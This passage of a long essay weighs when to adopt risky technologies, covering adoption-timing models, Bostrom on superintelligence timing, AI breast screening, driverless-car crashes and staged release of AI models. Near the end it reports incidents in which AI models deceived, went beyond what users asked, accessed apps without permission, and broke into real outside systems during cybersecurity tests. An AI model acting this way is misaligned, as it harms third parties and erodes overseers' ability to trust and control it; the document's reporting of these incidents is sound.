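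At a prior of 0.3, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second, for a total of 0.43. Adopting at half scale yields only about 0.13. It loses less in the first period, but if the technology is harmful, there is an even chance that the planner will miss the harm and expand. A planner who adopts at less than about 22 per cent of full scale would not change course after a quiet first period, so the small loss would bring no benefit.

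This all-or-nothing advice follows from the assumption that the chance of finding harm rises in proportion to use. That assumption fails in medical trials. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one victim, and giving the drug to millions more barely raises that chance. Suppose a first release at 10 per cent of full scale would reveal harm nine times in ten. At the same prior of 0.3, this limited release is worth about 0.53, more than full adoption. Learning by use is then a reason to start small and watch closely.

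In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly calls for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted test, then uses the results of any test to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. They are more pessimistic than Acemoglu and Lensman about taxes, because developers may judge the risks differently from the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe developers' expectations.

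Some harms appear only at scale. Testing a language model on a few thousand users could not show what it does to a whole country's schools, job market or news. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about the risk.

### When adoption cannot be undone

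In Gans's irreversible case, the planner can expand adoption in the second period but cannot reduce it. If harm comes to light, which happens with probability *μx*, society is stuck with adoption at level *x* and a net loss of *x(d − b)*. If no harm comes to light and the planner then adopts fully, the total expected payoff is

*x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d − μx²(d − b)]*

The terms in the square bracket are, in order, the benefit if no harm has come to light, the damage from harm that the planner missed, and the loss from being stuck. Collecting terms gives

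*(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)*

The last part is the value of learning. It is zero at *x* = 0, when the planner learns nothing, and zero again at *x* = 1, when the planner learns everything but can no longer act on it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of adoption:

*x = ½ + (b − μd)/[2δμ(d − b)]*

With a prior of 0.2, the best level of adoption in the first period is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69 per cent. The payoff is 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for none in the first period. If the prior is below about 0.15, the planner should adopt fully, even though this can't be reversed. Above 0.25, the technology does more harm than good on average, but partial adoption is still worthwhile up to a prior of about 0.29 because the planner learns from it. Above that, the best choice is not to adopt.

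These results follow directly from the payoffs. The January 2024 draft gives different formulas, which would put the reversible limit at 0.61 and irreversible adoption at 94 per cent, but those formulas do not follow from the draft's assumptions. The journal version, Gans (2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

The table gives the best level of first-period adoption for two priors. In the last two rows, tests always find any harm by the end of the first period, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

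| How harm comes to light | Can adoption be undone? | Prior of 20% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | Full | None |
| Only through use | Yes | Full | Full |
| Only through use | No | 69% | None |
| Through tests | Yes | Full | None |
| Through tests | No | None | None |

Imperfect tests can justify waiting. With a prior of 0.2 and irreversible adoption, the planner should hold off completely if tests would find existing harm more than about 37 per cent of the time, and otherwise adopt fully at once. Whether Acemoglu and Lensman's advice or Gans's is better for a particular technology therefore depends largely on how much its developers could find out before release.

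Society can partly choose how reversible adoption is. With a prior of 0.2 and learning by use, the best policy is worth 0.92 if adoption is reversible and 0.43 if it is not, so society should be willing to give up a good deal to keep adoption reversible. Gans suggests funding several different kinds of AI, so that regulators can switch to another if the dominant kind proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early military choices locked the industry into designs that were not the best for safety or efficiency.

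### Adding latency

Both models overstate how much early use reveals about harms that take years to appear, such as a cancer that develops 20 years after exposure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is as likely in the first year as in any later one, so every year without one is evidence of safety. In Gans's, full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period.

The following extension of Gans's model, which is not part of his paper, allows for latency. Suppose that if the technology is harmful, full adoption reveals this in the first period only with probability *s*, because only a share *s* of the harm has had time to show. After full adoption and no sign of harm, the planner's belief is

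*μ(1 − s)/(1 − μs)*

If *s* is 1, the absence of observed harm proves that the technology is safe. With a prior of 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, the planner's belief that the technology is harmful falls only to 0.18, so the planner has exposed everyone and learned almost nothing. In 1898, Stover made the mistake of taking his own good health as evidence that X-rays were safe.

Latency also removes most of the reason to hurry. Suppose that adoption is reversible and that the damage counts from the time of exposure, even if it becomes visible later. Full adoption is then worthwhile up to a prior of

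*(1 + δ)b/(d + δ[sb + (1 − s)d])*

This is 0.39 when *s* = 1, as in Gans, and 0.26 when *s* = 0.1, just above the 0.25 that applies when nobody learns anything.

But the same reasoning weakens one argument for caution. In the irreversible case with a prior of 0.2, going slowly is worthwhile only if *s* is above about 0.37. Below that, a planner who holds back for one period learns too little to justify the lost benefits. A delay has to be long enough for the harm to show, or include tests that reveal it sooner.

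A better policy for slow harms may be to expose a small group, follow it for at least as long as the harm is expected to take to appear, and only then expand. The two-period model leaves this option out. The group has to stay small until then, because otherwise use can multiply before the first people fall ill, as it could with X-rays. This policy delays large benefits when the technology is valuable, and it is useless for a dying patient. It suits healthy people who can do without the technology for a while.

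The word "reversible" can also mislead here, because in these models it means both that people can stop using the technology and that no further damage follows when they do. Dial painters could leave the factory, but the radium already in their bones continued to harm them.

### Who should look for the harm

The models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman treat knowledge of harm as arriving without anyone looking for it. In practice somebody has to look, and may have reasons not to. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), ask whether the firm or the regulator should look for harm.

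In this model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. A firm that spends a fifth of its resources on investigation has a 20 per cent chance of discovering how harmful the product is, but is less likely to succeed in developing it. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale, and a more thorough investigation costs more. Once the harm is known, the regulator chooses between a ban and a fine that lets the product stay on sale. If the harm is still unknown, the regulator cannot impose a fine but may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

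It is most efficient to give the main responsibility to whoever can investigate at the lower cost. Figueroa and colleagues think this is the regulator in aerospace, where development uses up scarce capital and talent but methods for assessing harm are well established. For digital platforms they think it is the firm, because regulators struggle to understand the product. In gene editing, investigation is costly for both, so the firm and the regulator should usually share the responsibility.

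Getting firms to investigate is difficult because the rules that lead regulators to make good decisions can discourage it. Suppose a product would earn its maker 10. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows the product while the harm is unknown. A firm that discovers harm then pays a fine of, say, 6 and keeps 4, whereas a firm that doesn't look can hope to keep all 10. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the firm can show how harmful it is. The firm still gains nothing by investigating, because the efficient fine in this case takes the whole profit of 10.

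To get firms to investigate, the regulator has to accept some worse decisions later. It could cap the fine at 6 when the expected harm is large, so that a firm that investigates keeps 4 instead of nothing, but this is lenient towards dangerous products. Or it could threaten to ban products of unknown harm even when the expected harm is small, though that may keep useful ones off the market.

When firms race for a market that only one can win, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because diverting resources to investigation makes a firm more likely to lose. But more firms are looking, and one discovery is enough. The total amount of investigation can rise if luck largely determines the winner, and tends to fall if the best-resourced firm nearly always wins.

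The model generously assumes that whatever a firm finds out becomes public. Grünenthal received reports of nerve damage but told a doctor who asked that it had heard of none. A firm that can hide what it finds is more willing to investigate, but the public may gain nothing from the investigation. Requirements to report bad results, like those the United States introduced after thalidomide, directly address this concealment, but they also give firms another reason not to investigate.

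### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if it might kill everyone. He measures the harm from delay in years of life lost. Gans's argument for learning by use doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to use the lesson, and Gans limits it to more ordinary harms such as job losses and misinformation.

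Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people who want to stop the development of superintelligence often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

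His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

*(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40*

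That holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. The limit also depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3 per cent in some of his later calculations, and applying it to this simple choice lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 per cent.

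A society can also delay the launch, since safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, a year's delay means that 2.5 per cent of people die before the launch. If the launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, an immediate launch would have killed half of that group on average. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. At a 20 per cent risk, the reduction has to be more than about 1.9 points. If research removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a society that starts at 50 per cent should wait nine or ten years, and one that starts at 20 per cent should wait only a few months.

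Bostrom's fuller models add discounting, a better quality of life after launch and people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. Many of the resulting delays are still short. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Developers can use the pause to learn in the lab, but some people will die during it whom an earlier launch might have saved.

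In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test the finished system repeatedly and use the results to decide when to launch. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time. Developers can therefore identify a very dangerous system quickly, but can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The tests still help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge would really hold off after a bad result.

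Bostrom's most important choice is to count only people now alive and leave future generations for another paper. He notes that his earlier work showed that even very long delays could be best if future people count and the delay reduces the risk of extinction. The restriction largely determines the answer, because dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe are similar losses for people now alive, but only the catastrophe also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later.

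In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper's restriction to existing people as "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish reckless-sounding advice and then say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. That is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom states in the subtitle that the paper is about existing people. But Häggström is right that a policymaker could easily remember the comparison to surgery and forget the restriction.

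He also objects that Bostrom measures people's welfare and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about what happens after they die, and few would accept a substantial chance of human extinction in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for people's concern for others, but only for those alive now.

Häggström's third objection, that Bostrom does not discuss consent, points to the main weakness of the surgical comparison. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

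Even a majority vote would leave a conflict, because the best date is not the same for everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or very poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a healthy majority voted to wait 20 years for a safer launch, many of the people it outvoted would die before then.

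## AI in breast screening and driverless cars

The models of when to adopt a technology rely on assumed probabilities, partly because most AI systems are too new to have a long record. Breast screening and driverless cars are exceptions. In both fields, companies put early systems into use years ago and later ones did better, so we can ask what harm the early use did and whether it helped.

### Computer-aided detection

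*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks possible cancers on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist then decides whether each mark needs follow-up. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, after promising results on test sets of selected mammograms.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare began paying more for mammograms read with CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Nobody had published strong new evidence in between, so the higher payment probably drove most of the growth.

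The test sets did not reliably predict how well CAD would work in ordinary screening, where only about five women in a thousand have cancer. For every real cancer that CAD marked, a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks. Software that finds most of the cancers in a test set can therefore be little use in a clinic.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in everyday practice, which covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), these seven then recalled 32 per cent more women for further tests and performed 20 per cent more biopsies, with no clear improvement in finding cancer early. Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer found with CAD came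 with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

Supporters of CAD objected that radiologists had used it for only 7 per cent of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read those with and without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. The study also covered the software's first years, when radiologists were still getting used to it.

Lehman and colleagues dealt with most of these objections. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009:

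| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled per 100 mammograms | 8.7 | 9.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change that. The extra recalls that Fenton found had disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, which would also explain why CAD didn't help them.

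The one sign of harm came from 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, whose sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup. It is still plausible, since a radiologist may look less carefully at an area that the software has left unmarked. An analysis by Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha, described in Radiology Business, also found that CAD sometimes led to missed cancers.

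### What CAD cost, and whether it helped later systems

Computer-aided detection (CAD) cost the United States more than $400 million a year. UCLA Health reports that over 92 per cent of American imaging facilities were using it by 2016, and that Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018. Radiologists could have switched the software off at any time, but their clinics would have lost income.

Besides costing money, CAD probably harmed some women. With CAD, radiologists found about 0.24 more cases of *ductal carcinoma in situ* (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) per 1,000 mammograms, but no more invasive cancer. Some of these growths would never have become dangerous, but doctors usually treat them. Lehman and colleagues' figures imply that American radiologists were reading about 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD by 2012. If CAD caused the whole difference, it led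 to about 6,000 additional diagnoses a year. This is only a rough estimate because their study was not randomised.

CAD might have been more useful in Britain, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a large English trial, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues found virtually the same detection rates with two readers as with one reader using CAD (*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, 2008). CAD could perhaps have replaced a second reader, but most American mammograms already had only one.

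There is little sign that twenty years of CAD made later systems much better. A clinic can't learn from a missed cancer unless somebody links the woman's diagnosis to her earlier mammogram. American clinics could claim payment for CAD without doing this. Fenton and Lehman could do it only because publicly funded researchers had linked mammogram records to cancer registries. Modern systems are trained on large collections of mammograms, which hospitals could have built without CAD. CAD's main benefit may have been to make radiologists more sceptical. Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, for example, cite its premature adoption as a warning about newer AI.

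### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of newer AI addressed the question that American insurers had skipped. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

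The researchers checked safety before the trial ended. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 participants. That difference could have been due to chance, but the result was good evidence that AI support was not making detection much worse.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the participants. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the control group's 109,692.

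Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, as CAD had shown. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These are often more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

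This difference, which news reports described as a 12 per cent reduction, was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that radiologists can do far less reading without missing many more cancers, but it does not yet show that AI support reduces the number missed.

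AI may also have increased overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the control group's radiologists will find at the next screening, and some may be overdiagnosed. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, small cancers are also the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Later screening rounds should help to show how many were.

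The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for AI to be introduced cautiously and monitored continuously. She says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have already started using AI support.

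Official advice is more cautious. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, in a version printed in July 2026, suggest using AI alongside two radiologists but advise against using it to replace one of them. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. Neither recommendation quite matches the MASAI method, which used one reader for some women and two for others.

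England is running a larger test before deciding. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. That cost is a small fraction of what the United States spent on CAD each year. In March, ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) reported that Google's system was about as accurate as radiologists in a British study of more than 175,000 women.

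Researchers are also using AI to decide who needs a more sensitive test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". This is a new use, and the MASAI results provide little evidence about it.

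### Two crashes, two companies

A faulty mammogram reading harms the woman being screened, but a driverless car can kill someone who never agreed to take part in a test. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. It had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid conflicts between the two systems.

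Uber relied on the safety driver to catch such errors, but she was looking at her phone. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely requires them to act. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining person was watching the road. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber stopped testing for nine months and sold its driverless car division in 2020.

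In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and injuring her severely.

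A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either, but probably would not have driven on with a person under the car. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting information about them. Cruise had not clearly told officials about the dragging, and it later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

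### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded more slowly. It relied on three main controls:

- *Operating area.* Waymo maps an area in detail and limits its cars to it. It opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta between 2023 and 2025.
- *Safety drivers.* Employees first sit behind the wheel in a new city. Waymo then usually carries its own staff without a safety driver, followed by selected passengers and finally the public.
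- *Remote support.* When a car meets a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, a remote worker can answer its questions or suggest a route. The software continues to drive, so remote support can't prevent a collision that is a second away.

Waymo tested on motorways for years before it began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025. Its first service area, suburban Phoenix, had wide roads and little rain. Good results there were weak evidence about San Francisco, which has hills, fog and many more pedestrians, so Waymo partly repeated the test in each new city.

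Waymo's staff have compared its crashes with those of human drivers. Their study (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles driven without a safety driver in four cities, up to January 2025. They calculated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less common. Waymo later reported about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes over a total of 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

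Waymo chose the methods and wrote the analysis, which is a reason for caution, but federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can check the counts. The hardest step is estimating the human crash rate, because many minor crashes go unreported and driving risks vary between streets. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, it found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. An error in the human benchmark is unlikely to explain differences this large.

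The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 1.5 deaths would be expected over 127 million miles at that rate. A total of zero, one or three would be weak evidence either way. RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

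Averages can also hide a specific fault. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That autumn, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin while children were getting on or off. The school district counted about twenty cases, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem, and in December the company issued another recall. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal officials opened an investigation. Because the cars all run much the same software, one mistake can recur across the fleet, though one update can also correct it in every car.

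### RAND's cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked in 2017 how safe driverless cars should be before companies may sell them widely. They compared releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release nearly always saved more lives than waiting, and in some scenarios the difference was more than half a million lives.

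A simplified calculation, with figures that are not RAND's, shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars take over another 2 per cent of all driving each year after their release. The number of lives saved in a year is

*40,000 × share of driving × reduction in risk*

If companies release the cars now, when they are 10 per cent safer, and the cars improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90 per cent safer, the cars save about 321,000 lives over 30 years. If companies instead test the cars for ten years and release them when they are 90 per cent safer, the cars save about 151,000.

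This example assumes that the cars improve as fast in testing as in use, so learning from use does not explain the difference. Only about 26,000 of the 321,000 lives are saved in the first ten years. Most of the advantage comes from starting to replace human drivers ten years sooner. If the cars improve more slowly without real customers, as RAND assumed, waiting leads to even more deaths. With a 15-year wait, the total falls to about 86,000.

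Backlash could reverse the result. Suppose a terrible crash in the third year leads to a 15-year ban, after which the cars return 90 per cent safer and start again from zero. Early release then saves only about 57,000 lives. It would still be the better choice on average unless the chance of such a ban exceeded about 64 per cent.

Of these assumptions, rapid spread has the weakest support in the record since 2017. Waymo's cars have driven 127 million miles over several years, about 0.004 per cent of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Expensive vehicles, mapping and the work of preparing each city have limited driverless cars at least as much as safety rules have. A year's delay would so far have caused few deaths directly, though it might also postpone the larger reduction in deaths that RAND had in mind.

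The assumption that use speeds improvement is partly right. Waymo learned from carrying passengers, and some problems, such as those with school buses in Austin, became clear only in regular service. But by early 2020 it had driven 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, and billions more in simulation. Much of its learning came before wide release, and it did not need hundreds of thousands of cars to learn the rest. Uber's and Cruise's experience suggests that a company learns little from use if it does not supervise its tests properly or report what went wrong.

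Backlash has so far fallen mainly on the companies responsible. Nine months after Herzberg died in the Phoenix area, Waymo began a paid service there, with safety drivers at first. It kept its California permits when Cruise lost its own, and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Gene therapy trials elsewhere also continued after Jesse Gelsinger's death. But two companies are a small sample, and neither crash involved a car full of children or a fault that affected a whole fleet at once.

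RAND's calculation also does not justify what Uber did in 2018, because it applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers. Uber's test cars had driven perhaps two or three million miles by then. At human drivers' fatality rate, the chance of a death over that distance is about 3 per cent. One death can't prove the cars were more dangerous, but Uber had no good evidence they were safer, and it had weakened the human backup meant to make up for this.

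## Staged release of general-purpose AI

Waymo could open its service one city at a time, and the MASAI trial tested AI on one task in one screening programme. *General-purpose AI* is harder to introduce gradually, because people can use a single model for many tasks its developer did not specify, and nobody can test them all first. *Staged deployment* means widening use in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. For a general-purpose model, the steps usually expand who can use it and what it will do for them.

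### From employees to the public

A cautious release can have five stages:

1. *Internal use.* The developer's own staff use the model, often on company computers.
2. *Outside testing.* Independent specialists look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards.
3. *Limited access.* Selected organisations use the model for real work.
4. *General access.* Anyone can use the model, but it runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor it, change it or switch it off.
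5. *Release of the weights.* The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a private copy and train away its safeguards.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Many companies never release weights, but the weights can still leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

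### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

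Between releases, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and gave four research groups early access. One group studied how extremists might use the model, and another studied how easily its text fooled people. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but little sign that the people discussing it could carry it out. Meanwhile, a student in Munich built his own version and decided not to publish it, but another group released a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could build one. By November, withholding the full model would have achieved little.

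GPT-2 may have been too weak to be much use to a propagandist, so nine months with little sign of misuse don't show that the staged release worked. Solaiman and colleagues concede that monitoring forums reveals little about governments and skilled criminals. Testing small versions first can also miss abilities that only a larger model has.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that research on social harms can take weeks to years. Outside testers who depend on a developer for early access may also hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

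### Claude Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In the system card, a published account of its tests, the company said that it would not make the model generally available. Through *Project Glasswing*, it instead gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

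Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others wondered whether it was marketing, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some compared it with GPT-2. The restriction could have been both good publicity and the right decision. It matters more whether defenders used their head start, because finding flaws quickly is of limited use if repairing them takes much longer. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported one firm's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which found that 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to the people responsible for the software.

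By September, Anthropic was offering one model in two forms, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, declined high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to other models. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards. Like thalidomide under restricted distribution, the model was safe enough for some people only under certain conditions.

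OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. It warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it stays within its instructions and limits, before more of OpenAI's staff could use it.

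Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the headline of *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), it also accessed apps without permission.

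OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model only four weeks earlier. An update can evidently behave worse than the version before it, so each one needs its own tests, as each batch of polio vaccine did. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can lead it to cancel a product. But outsiders can't tell whether the standard was strict enough, because OpenAI both set and applied it.

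### When a test harms outsiders

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

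In a similar failure at OpenAI, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened network access and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. OpenAI says it stopped some other training for two weeks and restarted the large run on 28 August.

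The first people to take a new drug are normally volunteers, but the organisations that these models broke into had not volunteered, and no one had yet decided to release the models. Internal testing therefore needs its own safeguards and stopping rule. Such tests are also difficult to make both realistic and harmless, because a convincing test needs working tools and targets that look real.

### Deploy, approve or delay

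Supporters of staged deployment argue that developers can't predict what millions of people will do with a model, so society has to learn by using models while they are still fairly weak. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-2, saying the delay gave the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Gans's model of learning by use partly supports the argument, provided that use reveals the harm in time and people can undo it.

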